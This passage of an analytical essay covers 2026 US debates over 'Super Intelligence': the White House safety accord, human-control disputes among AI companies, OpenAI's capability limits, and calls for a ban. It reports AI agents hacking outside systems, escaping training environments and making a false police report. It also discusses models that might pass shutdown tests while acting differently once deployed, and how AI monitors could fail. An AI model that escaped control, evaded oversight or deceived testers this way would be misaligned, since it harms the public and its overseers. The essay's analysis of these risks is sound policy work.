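Agencies have mostly complied, though unevenly. The National Science Foundation now describes itself as a major federal funder of "SI research" on its topic page, *Super Intelligence*. Wiley reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary AI standards, announced it was updating its communications. The administration has also used the name for new projects, including a competition for children and a Super Intelligence Task Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

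Even White House staff were still using the term "artificial intelligence" when Trump wrote on 8 October that anyone who used it was "THE ENEMY", according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026).

Giella found the same mixture of terms at two departments two months later. The State Department called Pax Silica, its programme to strengthen the AI supply chain, a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times further down the page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their descriptions, including the "Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization", or MAESTRO.

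The old term remains normal outside the executive branch. The day after Trump signed the order, Governor Newsom told California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. Dickey points out that organisations will therefore have to use both terms. A company that sells the same software to California and to a federal agency may have to call it AI in one contract and SI in the other.

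Entman observed that people who avoid a widely accepted term can sound less credible. That has not happened here, since Newsom and Lieu openly rejected the new term and Trump's own departments have not used it consistently. The change may even make the companies' forecasts harder to discuss, because if every prediction program is already called Super Intelligence, an official who wants rules for AI that outperforms all humans needs another term for it.

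The name may also encourage people to trust ordinary systems too much. In *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, Terrill (2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. An inflated name does little harm on a website about research grants, but it could matter more if a military officer had to decide whether to rely on a program that identifies targets.

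### The accord's four layers

The accord dealt with safety more directly. Sundar Pichai signed it for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, which included break-ins by OpenAI's agents. These incidents thus seem to have prompted the accord more than forecasts of superintelligence did.

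It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing":

1. The company puts internal controls on its models.
2. Other people inside the company check that the controls work.
3. Independent outside auditors examine them.
4. The board of directors oversees the whole process.

Large companies check their accounts in a similar way. Managers control spending, internal auditors test the controls, an outside firm audits the accounts, and an audit committee of directors supervises. The law supports each step. After Enron collapsed, Congress made the audit committee, rather than executives, responsible for hiring the outside auditor at listed companies. It also created a body to inspect auditors and made it a crime for executives to certify accounts they know to be false.

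The accord has no such legal support. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Nobody can use it to fine a company that ignores it, make a company publish an auditor's findings, or send in an auditor the company did not choose. The Federal Trade Commission could still act on a broken promise, because it has power over companies that deceive consumers and has treated false promises about privacy as deception. But the accord is only one page long and contains few promises precise enough to prove false.

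The value of the layers depends on how independent they are. Suppose the internal checkers at Halden, the hypothetical AI company, miss one serious fault in five, and its outside auditor does no better. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one fault in 25 will get past both. If the auditor just reruns Halden's own tests, one in five will, and the third layer will have added nothing. The fourth layer cannot make up for this, since directors do not usually test models themselves.

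Finding a fault is also not enough if executives ignore it. Basu writes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Board oversight would have helped only if the warnings had reached directors who were willing to delay a product.

### Police yourselves, or a start

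Basu summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated the accord as a success in itself, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to the president's leadership. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

Basu's summary is close to the administration's own view, though it sounds hostile. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Sacks and Basu largely agree on what the accord does but disagree on whether it is enough.

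Amodei's reading depends on what happens after the accord. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the commitments could still be put into law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, as California's SB 53 had done for earlier voluntary promises. But voluntary promises can also delay a law, because opponents can argue that the companies are already doing what it would require.

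Anthropic and OpenAI had discussed going further that month.

| Subject | Amodei, 12 September | OpenAI in September | Accord, 29 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Ongoing access much like an employee's, which governments should require | Altman promised employee-like access | Outside auditors, by voluntary promise |
| Pace of development | Every leading company should slow down | Altman agreed in principle, with no set amount | No slowdown |
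| Law | Governments should support some forms of coordination | The chief scientist wanted mandatory safety rules | Possible future laws or regulations |

The clearest overlap is in the use of evaluators, but the accord is weaker because an auditor who visits occasionally sees less than an evaluator who works inside the company every day. The third layer therefore required little of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised more. It may have required more of the other signatories, so it could still have spread a useful practice.

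All six companies signed the accord partly because it did not include a slowdown. Huang had opposed Amodei's plan for pacing two weeks earlier, but he sat beside Trump at the signing and said that "trust and innovation are not in conflict". He and Amodei could both sign the accord because it did not settle their disagreement. By not agreeing to limit development, the companies also avoided the most serious antitrust problem, over which consumers had already sued several of them.

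The overlap on evaluators does not prove that the White House took the idea from Amodei or Altman, because the FRONTIER Act and Illinois law already included outside audits, and such audits are an obvious response to a series of safety failures. The companies' promises probably made this part of the accord easier to agree on, because executives could accept it without changing their public positions.

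### The dialogue with China

International rules were another remedy the companies had linked to superintelligence. OpenAI had proposed an inspection authority in 2023, and Amodei wanted verifiable agreements with China as the last step of his plan. The administration used the word "superintelligence" but rejected new international institutions. Wiley reports that Kratsios told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should avoid creating international governance structures that could constrain innovation.

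Direct talks with China were more acceptable. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could be useful even without superintelligence. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese computers by accident, officials would need a quick way to explain that it was not a deliberate attack.

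Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that none of the written statements released after the talks included this agreement. The two governments may still have meant it, since leaders often agree on a principle before their officials draft a text. But without a text, outsiders cannot tell whether "involved" means that a person must approve each strike or only supervise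 the system that chooses the targets. Inspectors would also have nothing to verify, so the promise would not meet Amodei's condition for an agreement with China.

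## The companies' dispute over human control of superintelligence

China's account of the Shenzhen talks called for AI to remain "always under human control". Hardly anyone in the American industry would object to that phrase, because it does not specify which people would be in control or how. AI companies have filled in these details differently. In 2025 Meta promised every person a superintelligence of their own, and Microsoft promised a superintelligence with built-in limits. By November 2026 executives at Meta and OpenAI were warning against handover, which means giving AI systems lasting control over society's main decisions. Axios reported that a milder form of the handover idea was common inside Anthropic, and Amodei denied holding it.

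### Personal and humanist superintelligence

Zuckerberg set out Meta's position in *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025. He wanted everyone to have an AI that knows them well and helps them reach their own goals. In contrast, he wrote, other companies, which he did not name, wanted to use superintelligence to automate all valuable work and leave people living on a dole. He expected people's main computers to be glasses that see what the wearer sees and hear what the wearer hears.

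Meta sells such glasses and earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, which is worth more when the company knows more about each user. Two months after the letter, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements and posts they see. Under Zuckerberg's plan, individuals would tell the assistant what to do, but Meta would still train it, update it and decide what it records.

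If the main danger is that a few institutions will control AI, the natural remedy is to distribute it widely, and rules that delay new models look harmful. This view suits the politics of Meta, which opposed California's SB 1047 and set up its first super PAC a month after Zuckerberg's letter on personal superintelligence. But the vision in the letter cannot explain Meta's opposition to SB 1047, which came a year earlier. Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it let people download. That may be wise, but people who cannot run a model themselves depend on Meta for access to it.

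Microsoft announced "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025, the same week that OpenAI described the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*). Mustafa Suleyman, who also runs the group responsible for Bing and Copilot (Rediff, 2025), leads the project. He described systems that work within set limits on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, rather than one highly autonomous system with unlimited scope.

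This makes control easier partly by changing what people have to control. By Bostrom's definition, a system that can only diagnose diseases is not a superintelligence, and neither is a chess program. The timing of Suleyman's announcement also has a commercial explanation. Its contract with OpenAI had prevented Microsoft from pursuing AGI by itself until a new agreement removed that restriction about a week before the announcement.

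In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. These rules suit a company that sells software to large employers, who want AI agents to stay within their permissions. They could also cost Microsoft sales, because models that follow them would finish fewer tasks. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

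The code contains no requests to governments. Microsoft's closest policy request came in May 2023, when its *Governing AI* blueprint called for mandatory "safety brakes" on AI that runs critical infrastructure such as the power grid. Operators would have had to run these systems in licensed data centres. The proposal would make sense even if superintelligence were never built, and it would have favoured companies that own large data centres, including Microsoft.

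### Ball's attack on inevitability

Altman said on a podcast that he was worried about powerful companies dominating AI and about AI escaping human control. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reported that people took this as a reference to Amodei.

Dean Ball made a fuller argument on 18 November in *The Silent Consensus* (2026). Ball is OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser who worked on the AI Action Plan. *The Silent Consensus* adapts a lecture he gave at Harvard in October, and Ball noted that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. The Harvard Crimson reported on the lecture in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball said that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI surpasses people and increasingly runs companies and governments.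 He said that people in the industry did not necessarily think this was good, but shared an intuition that it was inevitable.

Critics of handover often confuse expecting it with wanting it, but the difference is important. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He told Teslo that this was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. Someone who believes this would probably want policy to focus on giving the future ruler good values, while someone who thinks handover is avoidable has more reason to defend human institutions.

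Ball's main evidence was the labour market. He argued that if believers in the consensus had heard a description of today's AI five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a reasonable criticism of their timing, but it is weaker evidence of where AI will lead. The consensus concerns systems that surpass people at nearly everything, and people may keep their jobs until such systems exist and then lose them quickly.

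Ball conceded that he might be wrong, and that "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to go if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors. This concession matters more than the unemployment figures, because competition is the most plausible way for people to lose control without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose Halden's managers take a day to approve each price change, while a rival lets its AI change prices every minute. If the AI sets prices well, Halden will lose customers until it lets an AI set its prices too. Ball urged people to use AI to expand their own abilities, but Halden's managers could follow that advice and still approve changes too slowly to compete.

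*Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar point from an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon". He wrote that opposing a handover of control is easy in principle, but that organisations succeed by embracing AI and end up giving more of themselves to it. The expectation that Ball attacked therefore also existed at his own company.

### The accusation against Anthropic

The Riemann proof made the dispute more urgent. Reflecting on the proof, Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Mills (2026) quoted him in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios article published on 25 November. The article was about what she called a common view inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI.

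Mills relied partly on people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions, whom she did not name. They said some employees agreed that people would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. She noted that critics at rival companies had not publicly named Anthropic. She also collected Amodei's own remarks:

- In February 2026 he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI.
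- The same month, he said democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
- In 2024 he said that AI systems could lead research projects and give orders to human scientists.
- In *Machines of Loving Grace* he suggested that AI systems might distribute resources to people according to what the systems thought worth rewarding, in a way "derived from human values". He presented this as one possible future economy.

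The argument for the first of these is strong when AI is better at a task. Suppose an AI gets 99 per cent of a hospital's yes-or-no treatment decisions right, a doctor gets 90 per cent right, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 decisions they will disagree about 108 times, and the AI will be right in about 99 of those cases. If the doctor always has the final word, the hospital will make about 90 more mistakes than if the AI always has it.

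A hospital that follows the AI has delegated a task but kept control, because it can switch to another system or go back to its doctors. Most of Amodei's examples are delegation of this kind, and Mowshowitz called the Axios framing uncharitable because anyone who uses an AI coding tool already gives it some power to decide. But delegation can gradually become permanent. Doctors who stop making these decisions will lose practice, and returning to them after ten years might lead to many more deaths. Amodei's remark about distributing resources comes closest to describing a handover of control, because people who depended on AI systems for their income would find it hard to take power back from those systems.

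Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. An Anthropic spokesperson had told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman agreed with him.

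Amodei clearly denied wanting humans to surrender free will to AI, but he was less clear about delegating decisions to it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks. Those remarks are compatible with the denial if elected governments choose which decisions to delegate. However, voters could also choose to hand over nearly everything. A democratic process would make that choice legitimate, but later voters might be unable to reverse it.

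Mowshowitz accepted the denial because it matched every other public statement by Amodei he could find. The closest thing to contrary evidence was a slide that came out in litigation and described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Axios called it a product vision slide, but Mowshowitz traced it to a 2023 presentation on Anthropic's safety policy. He doubted that the company had fully approved it or that Amodei had written it.

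Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supported handover, and said other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit. He also pointed to Anthropic's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, where he says support for handover is mainstream. The movement's views are only weak evidence of what Amodei believes. Other Anthropic leaders' statements are better evidence of the company's views, but they are mixed. Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher who joined Anthropic from OpenAI, has disavowed the silent consensus.

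Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside AI companies. The estimate is Teslo's impression, not a survey result, and she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she published her essay. The figure also depends on whether "supports" includes people like the employee she met, who regarded handover only as better than extinction.

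Lovely (2026) objected more broadly in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, arguing that a truly democratic approach was incompatible with building machines to replace people, since nobody had voted for this. The objection applies equally to OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and a company cannot answer it by promising who will control the finished system.

The companies also had a political reason to sound firm about human control. Mills reported that some AI leaders were privately frustrated by talk of turning decisions over to AI because they feared it would feed the public backlash. That week Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Musk was less reassuring, repeating his old view that people would become like pet Labradors once superintelligence arrived.

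### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On 30 November, hours after Amodei published his principles for a law, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI proposed a limit on superintelligence. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human empowerment as both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit how capable it becomes compared with people. Newton (2026) reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that such a limit was already much discussed at a conference of AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders in early October.

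The statement proposes two principles for standards that all frontier companies would share:

1. Limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow.
2. A requirement to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going past each capability threshold.

The statement says the demonstration for the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. It adds that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier company should make the same commitment.

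Even if a company built a perfectly aligned AI, OpenAI writes, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This goes further than its position in November 2025, when it said only that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to align and control it. That position suggested that enough technical work would solve the problem. With the new statement, OpenAI partly concedes a point that Mowshowitz had already made in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, where he criticised the company for assuming that AI could remain a "mere tool" indefinitely.

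OpenAI wants to measure intelligence mainly by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the calculation takes the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If there are N of these, with probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

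A model that gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two tokens has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had given each token a probability of 1/4. Lower scores are better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

The first principle requires comparing models with people, and perplexity is a poor way to do that. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* that people are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models. A limit set near human perplexity would therefore have ruled out models that were plainly not superintelligent. OpenAI would need other evidence to decide which perplexity score corresponds to a dangerous lead over people.

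Faisal reports two more problems, both of which Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who proposed the measure, has acknowledged. The scores are hard to compare between companies, and they do not measure the gains a model makes by reasoning at length before it answers, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while making its model much better at mathematics or hacking. OpenAI also calculated its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

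The promise that limits will loosen as people become more capable creates another difficulty. If human ability includes what people can do with AI, each new model raises the limit for the next one. OpenAI's April definition of superintelligence had the same feature.

Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits in *People must remain in control of the future*. This is slightly unfair to the second principle, which could stop a company that failed to demonstrate adequate safeguards, although someone would have to judge the demonstration. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the statement does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It does not mention governments either, although Altman had asked the UN Security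 Council in September for shared international standards. Without government involvement, an agreement among competitors to limit their products would also face the same antitrust problem as Amodei's pacing plan.

*Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), on OpenAI's own blog, describes the weakness well. It opens with James Madison's question of whether it is enough to trust "parchment barriers" against the spread of power. Madison thought written limits would fail unless somebody had the means and motive to enforce them.

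A limit on intelligence would hurt the leading company most. OpenAI was probably the leader when it suggested a similar limit in 2023, but Mills wrote that by November 2026 many people saw Anthropic as ahead. The new proposal is therefore weaker evidence of sincere belief than the old one. OpenAI did make some sacrifice in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. The rest of its message suits its business, which is selling access to powerful AI. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* argues that the future will be safer if many people have that access.

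EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Altman said he and Brockman, the two executives who signed the statement, both thought giving AI control would be a "terrible idea", but that they differed on the risks and safeguards.

### How people would stay in control

None of the four companies has explained how people would reliably control a system far more capable than they are, though each has proposed part of an answer.

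| Company | Proposed means of control | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Individuals direct their own AI | How anyone would control the underlying model |
| Microsoft | Narrower systems that accept shutdown | How to make a more capable model obey |
| OpenAI | Limits that loosen as safeguards improve | Where the limits are and who enforces them |
| Anthropic | Democratic oversight, with laws that slow or block dangerous models | How officials would oversee a system they do not understand |

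Testers can check whether a current model follows Microsoft's shutdown rule by telling it to stop. A more capable model might recognise the test, stop every time, and behave differently once it was running a company's computers. OpenAI's monitoring test is useful because a model would be held back if people could not notice this change. The test is a way to avoid building a system that people cannot control, but it does not show whether they could ever control a superintelligence.

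The most detailed mechanism in this debate comes from Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI. In Mowshowitz's summary, Barak would use AI systems to monitor and control other AI systems. Developers would keep well-aligned systems more capable than misaligned ones, and use that advantage to keep the misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. People would not have to follow everything the most capable system did, because trusted systems would check it for them.

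This is at least an explanation, but people would still have to know that the monitors were trustworthy. If a monitor understood things its supervisors did not, they would be relying on its reports much as they would rely on the system it was watching. Barak himself thinks the present path leads to a rapid loss of control. His scheme also depends on limiting how fast AI improves, and he has no good method for choosing such a limit or making companies keep to it. Mowshowitz praised Barak's post but thought it confirmed his own view of the industry, that "The Plan is No Plan". He knows of no good way to keep control of superintelligent AI other than not building it.

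Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, has made the more modest request that companies report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated. Such reports would not keep humans in control, but they could reveal that companies had begun handing control to AI. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code in September. That figure alone does not show that people have lost control, since they may still choose what Claude builds and check the results. A useful report would also have to state how often people reject the AI's work and whether they still understand what they approve.

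## Calls to prohibit superintelligence

Others share Mowshowitz's view that the way to keep control of superintelligence is not to build it. Since October 2025, more than 70,000 people have signed a call for a ban, and in November 2026 four nonprofits asked a California court to stop five American developers from building more capable models. These critics largely believe what AI companies say about the technology but reject the companies' conclusion that developers should keep going, whether at full speed or at the slower pace Amodei proposed.

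### The argument and the companies' replies

The critics' argument is that superintelligence may be near and nobody knows how to control it, so nobody should build it until that changes.

AI companies say superintelligence may be near when they ask for power lines and new economic policies, so they can hardly dispute it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for many years. As evidence that it could come soon, they cite independent experts whose median forecasts for AI that automates AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, gives an even shorter timeline, writing in *Why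 I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that agents smarter than any living person could exist "within the next couple of years".

The premise about control is more controversial. Engineers produce a model's behaviour through training, which adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a model made a particular choice. Scher and colleagues point out that developers have not solved much easier problems, such as stopping users from persuading a model to break its rules or stopping a model from cheating on its tasks. They expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

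Amodei replies that the risk depends on how carefully developers build the system, but this does not show that anyone has a method that works for superintelligence. He has a better argument against a pause in 2023, which is that the models of the time were too simple to learn much from. If researchers generally can't learn much from simpler models, a ban could also hold back the research needed to lift it. But Amodei thinks the models of 2026 do misbehave in ways worth studying, so this argument is weaker against stopping now.

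The companies also argue that the benefits are large enough to justify some risk, and Amodei has written that people would lose those benefits if development stopped. Scher and colleagues answer that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely.

If superintelligence ended all deaths on the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, each year of delay would mean about 60 million deaths in a population of 8 billion. A delay that cut the chance of extinction by five percentage points would save 400 million people on average, as many as die in just under seven years. But MIRI's researchers think the halt might last decades. During a 30-year delay, 1.8 billion people would die, so the delay would have to cut the risk by at least 22.5 points to be worthwhile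 for people alive today. The case for a long ban therefore needs a high estimate of the risk, a more modest estimate of the benefits, or concern for the future generations that extinction would prevent.

The companies most often reply that rivals would build superintelligence anyway. Scher and colleagues report that Musk has given this as a reason for taking part. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several leading laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The employees asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research.

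MIRI's researchers agree that stopping alone would achieve little. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement between only the United States and China would probably last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. They therefore want a worldwide agreement. The prospect of rivals catching up is a good argument against one company or country stopping alone, but it counts against a treaty only if countries would refuse to sign or would cheat.

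### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 call for a pause, published a one-sentence statement on 22 October 2025. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives its full text, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold:

1. There is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
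2. There is "strong public buy-in".

The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. The prohibition proposed in the 2025 statement has no time limit, but it applies only to superintelligence, so developers could keep improving other AI tools.

People with little else in common have signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. The Future of Life Institute has counted 71,390 signatures. Such varied support makes a hidden commercial motive less likely, but most signatories are not experts on whether superintelligence can be controlled.

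The second condition is independent of the first. Even if scientists agreed that a superintelligence would obey its owners, the public could still reject it because it would take their jobs or make those owners too powerful. The statement does not specify how to measure either condition, so a determined group of sceptics could deny that a consensus existed, and a government that wanted to proceed could commission a favourable poll.

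Two weeks later, OpenAI said that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to control it. This resembled the first condition, but the campaigners want to prohibit development, while OpenAI's wording would allow a company to build the system and then decide whether it was safe to release. This difference matters because agents have already escaped during internal tests.

### How a treaty could ban something nobody can test for

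MIRI's researchers define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines it more narrowly as an AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Both definitions would be of little use to an inspector. Nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity, and the test could only be run after the system had been built.

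The draft treaty therefore regulates a proxy, the number of computing operations used in training. It treats anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to prove the developer's intent.

| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Under 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Developer reports it in advance, and inspectors can monitor or pause it |
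| Over 10^24 operations | Prohibited, with possible exemptions |
| Further training of a finished model, over 10^23 operations | Prohibited, with possible exemptions |

The treaty's upper limit on training compute is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and a tenth of the one in Anthropic's June framework. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations for R1, so even that model would have been illegal to train. People could keep using existing models. The treaty's governing council could, by a two-thirds vote, exempt work such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

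Inspectors would enforce the limits by controlling chips. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. The treaty would work in roughly this order:

1. Governments find existing chips, using sales records, intelligence work, electricity consumption and whistleblowers.
2. Within 120 days, they move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities.
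3. Inspectors track new chips from the factory, so that nobody can smuggle them elsewhere.
4. Inspectors check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. At first this requires people on site, though devices built into the chips might later do some of the work.

A cluster at the limit of sixteen H100s performs at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so it would take two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations, or four years at a more realistic half speed. Someone could reach it sooner by secretly linking several small clusters, which the draft prohibits.

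These limits, like the threshold in OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an inspectorate, would go out of date as training methods improved. The draft treaty therefore lets the head of the new agency change them immediately in an emergency. The change can last 30 days, after which the council must approve it. This is much faster than the process in Anthropic's October draft bill, under which only Congress could have tightened the rules.

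Scher and colleagues' proposal would also restrict research into better training methods. This may be the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher can work on a new idea with much less equipment than a data centre has. It also intrudes most on ordinary scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues compare the restriction with limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research and want to keep it narrow, but that could be difficult because a better training method can improve harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

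They acknowledge that the agreement would also give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. In 2025 they thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that governments did not yet have the political will. Since then, developers have kept training stronger models, which the plan would leave in use.

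### Using the companies' warnings in court

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with recent incidents, including the July attack by OpenAI's agents and a false report that one of Anthropic's models made to the Philadelphia police. It then cites the companies' forecasts of catastrophe and runaway self-improvement, and adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

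The plaintiffs quote the chief executives of four of the companies and a paper from Google DeepMind, but some quotations are much better evidence than others. Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" is recent and specific, although it covers outcomes other than extinction. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Altman's remark that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime, dates from 2015 and sounds at least partly like a joke. Zuckerberg acknowledged only that superhuman AI raised "many important concerns".

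California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, developing superintelligence, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to people's use of their property.

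The nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of the complaint. The other would stop them from letting AI autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable AI. The first order goes further than the 2025 statement because it would block every improvement in capability, even in systems far from superintelligence.

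It would also need a proxy for capability, because a new model might be better at biology but worse at mathematics, and a judge would have to decide whether the model was "more capable". The objection that rivals would continue development is much stronger here than against a treaty, because a California court cannot stop Chinese developers.

The plaintiffs must first show that they have a right to sue, which under this California law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. The state's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, so this claim is plausible. Persuading a judge to freeze much of an industry because of a future danger will probably be harder. The incidents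 may help the plaintiffs more than the forecasts, because the incidents have already happened.

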